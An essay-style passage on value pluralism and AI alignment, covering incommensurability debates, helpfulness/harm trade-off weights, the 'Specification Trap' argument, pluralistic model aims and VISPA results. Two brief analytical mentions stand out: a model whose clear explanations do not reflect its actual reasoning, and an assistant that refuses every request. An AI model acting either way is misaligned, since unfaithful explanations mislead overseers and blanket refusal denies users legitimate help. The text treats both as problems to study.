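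The monist Thomas Hurka replied that we could still have regrets if there were only one value. If someone can give either five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Ben, giving ten to Ben is better, but Ann still gets nothing. The encyclopedia argues that this explains why we feel regret for Ann, but not why we feel that something of moral value has been lost, because a monist who counts only pleasure has no moral reason to care who gets it.

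Joseph Raz held that refusing to trade a friendship for money is part of valuing the friendship. He gave the example of being offered a large payment to leave one's spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz thought that companionship and money have no common measure, and that people who don't see this are incapable of real companionship, although their lives may go well in other ways. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, which would mean that anyone who chose the money was acting against reason.

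Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, such as those of marriage. A monist could add that Raz explains why good spouses refuse to compare but does not show that comparison is impossible. People who put a price on their marriage probably have worse marriages, so a monist can consistently advise against making decisions by calculating well-being. Raz's example is therefore better evidence about how people should treat some values than about whether those values share a scale.

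### Why a monist would state the weights

The monist's strongest reply concerns a team's choice of which version of a system to release. Suppose one version of an assistant answers 90% of reasonable medical questions and complies with 4% of harmful requests, while a more cautious version answers 80% and complies with 1%. A company that releases the first version accepts three more percentage points of harm in return for ten more of help. If it has a fixed exchange rate between the two, it must think one point of harm is no worse than losing about 3.3 points of help.

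Suppose the company later gives up 12 points of help to remove two points of harm. It now treats a point of harm as at least as bad as losing six points of help, and no fixed rate fits both decisions. There may be a good reason, such as that the newer model could help attackers do more damage. But if the company hasn't written down a rate, nobody is likely to notice the change or ask about it.

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for explicit trade-offs. Because training often settles the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness implicitly, they recommend reporting each objective separately and stating any formula that combines them, so that others can propose a different one.

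A pluralist can accept this advice. The figure of 3.3 describes what the company did, and doesn't show that help and harm have a correct exchange rate. A team should therefore publish its weights as a decision that people can challenge, not as a measurement.

Monists also claim to explain more. A list of values doesn't explain what makes each entry valuable, while a monist can answer that they all contribute to well-being. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if there really are several values. The monist also has to show that the basic value is a single thing, because "well-being" may only be a name for a group of values, as "human welfare" is in the list of thirteen.

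### Whether rational choice needs a common scale

If the pluralist is right that some values have no common scale, it may seem that nobody can choose rationally between designs that serve different values. This inference assumes both that people can't compare such designs without a common scale and that they can't choose rationally between designs they can't compare.

The first step does not hold in general. Williams called the assumption behind it "utterly baseless", since people weigh beauty against cost without converting both into a common unit. An app that saves its users a minute a year by publishing their medical records is clearly worse than one that does neither, even if time and privacy share no unit.

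Some comparisons are harder, such as Raz's example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. *Incommensurable Values* sets out what Chang calls the small-improvement argument.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career would be better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one.
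4. The original careers are therefore not equally good either, because if they were, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and the person just can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that these are borderline cases. Chang believes that the careers are related in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo, for instance, worked in such different fields that neither is more creative than the other, but they aren't equally creative either. Chang thinks we can still compare them, because both are clearly more creative than a bad sculptor.

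Engineers can use the argument as a test without settling this dispute. If two alarms seem equally good, the team can ask whether an extra month of battery life in one of them would decide the choice. If it would, the alarms were probably close to equal and the team can pick the cheaper one. If it wouldn't, the team should look again at what tenants would gain and lose with each alarm.

The second step depends on what rational choice requires. Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means choosing an option that isn't worse than any other. If two designs are incomparable, neither is optimal, but a team that maximises can justify choosing either. Raz similarly thought that reasons can make several options eligible, and that a person then simply chooses one. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally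 justified choice*, contrasts this with Chang's view that many of these options are on a par, which allows a justified choice between them. Chang thinks that a choice between truly incomparable options can't be justified, but Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that people who share her general approach can accept that it can.

Choosing without a reason seems fine when the options are a banana and a pear, but less so when the choice affects other people. Tenants who lose some privacy are entitled to a reason. The housing association can explain what they gain in safety, even if it can't show that the gain outweighs the loss, and it can let each tenant choose an alarm where that is practical.

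A series of choices can also leave a system worse on every value, even if each choice seems acceptable when it is made. Suppose an assistant's first version scores 80 for honesty and 60 for kindness, the second scores 60 and 80, and the third 78 and 58. If the two values have no common scale, the second version may be no worse than the first, and the third no worse than the second. But the third is worse than the first on both values. Broome, responding to a similar puzzle about careers, argues that choosing one option over another also means rejecting anything worse than the option turned down. A team can apply this by comparing each new version with all earlier ones, instead of only the latest.

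### The Specification Trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that pluralism is a problem for the way developers train AI. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a revision in April 2026 limited its claim to static objectives. Its argument from pluralism goes roughly as follows.

1. People have several basic values, and some of these have no common measure.
2. No complete ordering of outcomes, from best to worst, can therefore represent human values.
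3. A utility function or reward model gives every outcome a number, which does put all outcomes in order.
4. A system that optimises for this number follows that order.
5. A fixed objective must therefore distort human values, whether through arbitrary weights, through rankings that contradict one another or by leaving some values out.

Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Developers can give each a weight and add up the scores, but Spizzirri thinks there is no correct set of weights.

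The step from 1 to 2 needs more support than pluralism alone provides, because people might still be able to rank every pair of outcomes even if values have no common unit. Cases like the lawyer and the clarinettist could provide that support, so the second premise is plausible.

The conclusion is also too strong. Suppose outcome A is better than B, and C can't be ranked against either. The order A, C, B keeps the one correct ranking and adds two others. Any finite set of outcomes has a complete order that keeps all the correct rankings, and a system that follows it never chooses an outcome when a better one is available. The harm is that the system settles each open question the same way every time, so an assistant might always choose candour over kindness where a thoughtful person would vary. The developers would also have to know the correct rankings to construct such an order.

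Developers can also work with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. They discard any option that another option beats on at least one value and matches or beats on the rest. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri accepts that this approach represents plural values better, but points out that the system still has to pick one option when it acts. It must then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person is impractical for millions of decisions.

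By Sen's standard, an arbitrary choice among options that are really incomparable is justified, so Spizzirri is wrong to treat such a choice as giving up on alignment. The bigger problem is that the frontier can include terrible options. An assistant that refuses every request complies with no harmful ones, so it may be on the frontier even though it is useless. Developers can remove such options by setting a minimum for each value, but they have to decide how high each minimum should be.

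Spizzirri adds two problems. One is the gap between what people choose and what they ought to choose, which Manders-Huits also raised. The other is that using a system can change what a value means. For example, developers might try to make a model transparent by training it to give clear explanations. If it later learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful, and the original objective doesn't distinguish the two. Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Using several objectives, for instance, helps with plural values, but someone still has to choose the objectives, and their meanings may then change.

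Judging each case separately is an alternative to fixed weights. Many pluralists appeal to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability of an experienced and virtuous person to see what a situation requires. It is difficult to explain how this ability works without reducing it to a hidden calculation. AI models raise a further difficulty because their judgement comes from training, which may already have used a single score.

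Spizzirri favours an "open specification", under which a system would resolve conflicts between values in context and keep revising its understanding of values through contact with people. Retraining a model on newer preferences wouldn't be enough, because its objective would stay fixed between updates. Spizzirri admits that an open system could drift or be manipulated, and that critics could fairly call the idea a placeholder for a solution. Until someone builds such a system, the paper gives developers better reasons to revise their objectives than to abandon them. Spizzirri also accepts fixed objectives for limited tools that people monitor, a category that includes most of the products in value sensitive design.

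### Three ways to serve many outlooks

Developers have to decide what an assistant should do when its users disagree, even if philosophers never settle whether there are several basic values. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues described three aims, which later researchers have used to build and test systems.

- An *Overton* pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
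- A *steerable* model answers from a particular outlook on request, such as that of a religion or a school of ethics.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose a survey asks adults whether parents may read a fifteen-year-old's private messages, and 60% say yes, 30% say only if the child may be in danger, and 10% say never.

| Aim | What the model does | Who sees the answer "never" |
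|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three answers every time | Every user |
| Steerable | Gives the answer that fits the requested outlook | Users who ask for an outlook that supports it |
| Distributional | Gives one answer each time, in the survey's proportions | About one user in ten |

No single response can satisfy all three aims. The Overton model always includes all three answers, but the distributional model must give a plain "yes" 60 times out of 100. If a strict father asks the steerable model for a strict parent's view, he gets only that view, although he may be the person who most needs to hear the others.

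Each aim also requires a decision about whose views count. The developers of an Overton model must decide which answers are reasonable, and can create a false balance if they include too many. A steerable model needs limits on which outlooks it will adopt. A distributional model needs a population to match, and will repeat harmful opinions if enough people in that population hold them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton and distributional aims may conflict, and think different aims suit different uses. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, for example, but an answer drawn at random from that population's opinions is of little use to a worried parent.

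They also found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant can make it less distributional. They measured the distance between models' answers and those of people in the United States, where 0 means that both gave each answer in the same proportions. For the 7-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 after it. It also rose in nearly all their other comparisons. One likely reason is that base models learn to imitate text in proportion to how often people write it, while preference training rewards the answers that judges like best.

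### How VISPA performs

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for all three aims. The system uses a pool of 31 values: Schwartz's ten, six cultural dimensions, seven moral theories, four AI safety concepts and four others, including honour and karma.

1. Software scores how relevant each value is to the question and keeps the top six.
2. A model writes a separate comment for each of the six values. While it writes, the system adds the direction for that value to the model's activations.
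3. A main model combines the comments. It summarises them all for the Overton aim, uses the most relevant one for the steerable aim, and for the distributional aim merges the answers they favour into one set of proportions.

Writing the comments separately avoids pushing a model in six directions at once, which tends to dilute every value. Zheng and colleagues compared VISPA with ModPlural, which combines several specially trained models, and Ethos, which prompts one model to play different characters. The table gives their results on general questions, with Llama 2 (13 billion weights) as the main model.

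| Aim | Measure | ModPlural | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Expected values that the response covers | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steerable | Responses that reflect the requested outlook | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distributional | Distance from people's answers (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

VISPA did much better than Ethos only at matching a population. In tests on health questions, VISPA covered the most values with five of the seven main models, and Ethos covered the most with the other two. No system covered even half of the expected values with any model. Two annotators compared Overton responses to 100 health scenarios. They preferred VISPA to Ethos in 55% of comparisons and rated 30% as ties.

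The choice of values made surprisingly little difference to coverage. Zheng and colleagues also used Schwartz's ten values for every question with six of the main models, and the results stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of VISPA's. With one model, six values picked at random did slightly better than the six most relevant. Selecting relevant values helped more with matching a population than with coverage.

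One example suggests that the pool may lack some relevant values. For the scenario of destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the expected values include property rights and environmental protection, but VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. A comment on justice might still mention property, but no value in the pool is specifically about ownership.

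Most of the main models had between 7 and 14 billion weights, and several are now old, so current models might do better. The coverage measure also relies on software that checks whether a response implies each expected value. A response could score well by mentioning many values without helping anyone decide between them.

### Who chooses the categories

VISPA's developers chose its 31 values, the tool that ranks them and the population it should match. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes first-order choices like these, about which values to include and how to measure them, from second-order choices about who has the authority to decide this and by what process.

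One of the first-order choices is how to combine people's judgements. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula for doing this when *n* people each give an answer a score *j*:

((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, the result is the average score. As α increases, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters, as in maximin. Suppose three people give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.3 to 5, but the second wins if only the lowest score counts. Two companies with the same scores could therefore train their models towards different answers if they chose different values of α. The formula also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

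Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial variety hides a single standard. For example, a company might let users choose between a warm, a formal and a witty assistant, while one reward model determines what all three may recommend. Consulting thousands of people doesn't rule this out if the company alone decides what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" that would document these choices.

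In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh complained that many projects lack a theory of pluralism, and suggested drawing on theories such as Schwartz's. That would give developers clearer categories, but it wouldn't settle who should choose them. Kasirzadeh also argued that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism. This is probably right, but some ways can still be wrong, such as consulting only the company's own staff about a product for the whole public.

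In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that a model can offer many answers that all rest on categories the people affected never chose and can't change. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening", where an ontology is a system's working assumptions about what exists and what counts as evidence. *Outcome pluralism* means variety in a system's answers, while *procedural pluralism* means that the people affected have a say over its categories, evidence and later revisions. *Model Plurality*, a 2024 position paper, had already warned that widely used models could make people's basic concepts more alike, and recommended developing many different models.

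Mushkani illustrates the problem with three earlier projects on city streets and public spaces.

- In the first, participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The participants then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. To train an image generator, the researchers used majority votes to mark one image in each pair as better. People often preferred the trained model's images, but they also gave many neutral answers, which could have meant that they saw a balanced trade-off or that a picture couldn't show what mattered.
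- In the second, a model learned from residents' ratings to judge from photographs how inclusive a street is. Residents connected inclusiveness with acceptance and belonging, among other things, but the model could drift towards how attractive a street looks.
- In the third, twelve people described 100 street scenes on 30 dimensions. On some of these they disagreed more than chance would predict, so there was no agreed answer against which to call a model accurate.

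Participants in the first project helped choose the categories, but the researchers lost much of the detail later, when they turned the comparisons into training data. Developers therefore need to keep the neutral answers and minority views, as well as ask the public for a list of values at the start.

Mushkani proposes an audit that checks, among other things, whether the people affected can challenge a system's categories and whether anyone has to respond. The audit is untested, and all the examples come from Mushkani's own research on cities. It could also burden communities with unpaid work, so Mushkani recommends paying participants and limiting what each consultation covers.

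A city can't reopen every definition whenever someone objects. Mushkani accepts provisional decisions, as long as officials record dissent and people have a way to get them revised. Suppose a wheelchair user objects to a high inclusiveness score for a street with a broken lift. Asking the model for answers from ten different outlooks won't help if they all rely on photographs that don't show the lift. She needs an official who has to respond to her and can add maintenance records to the evidence or withdraw the score.
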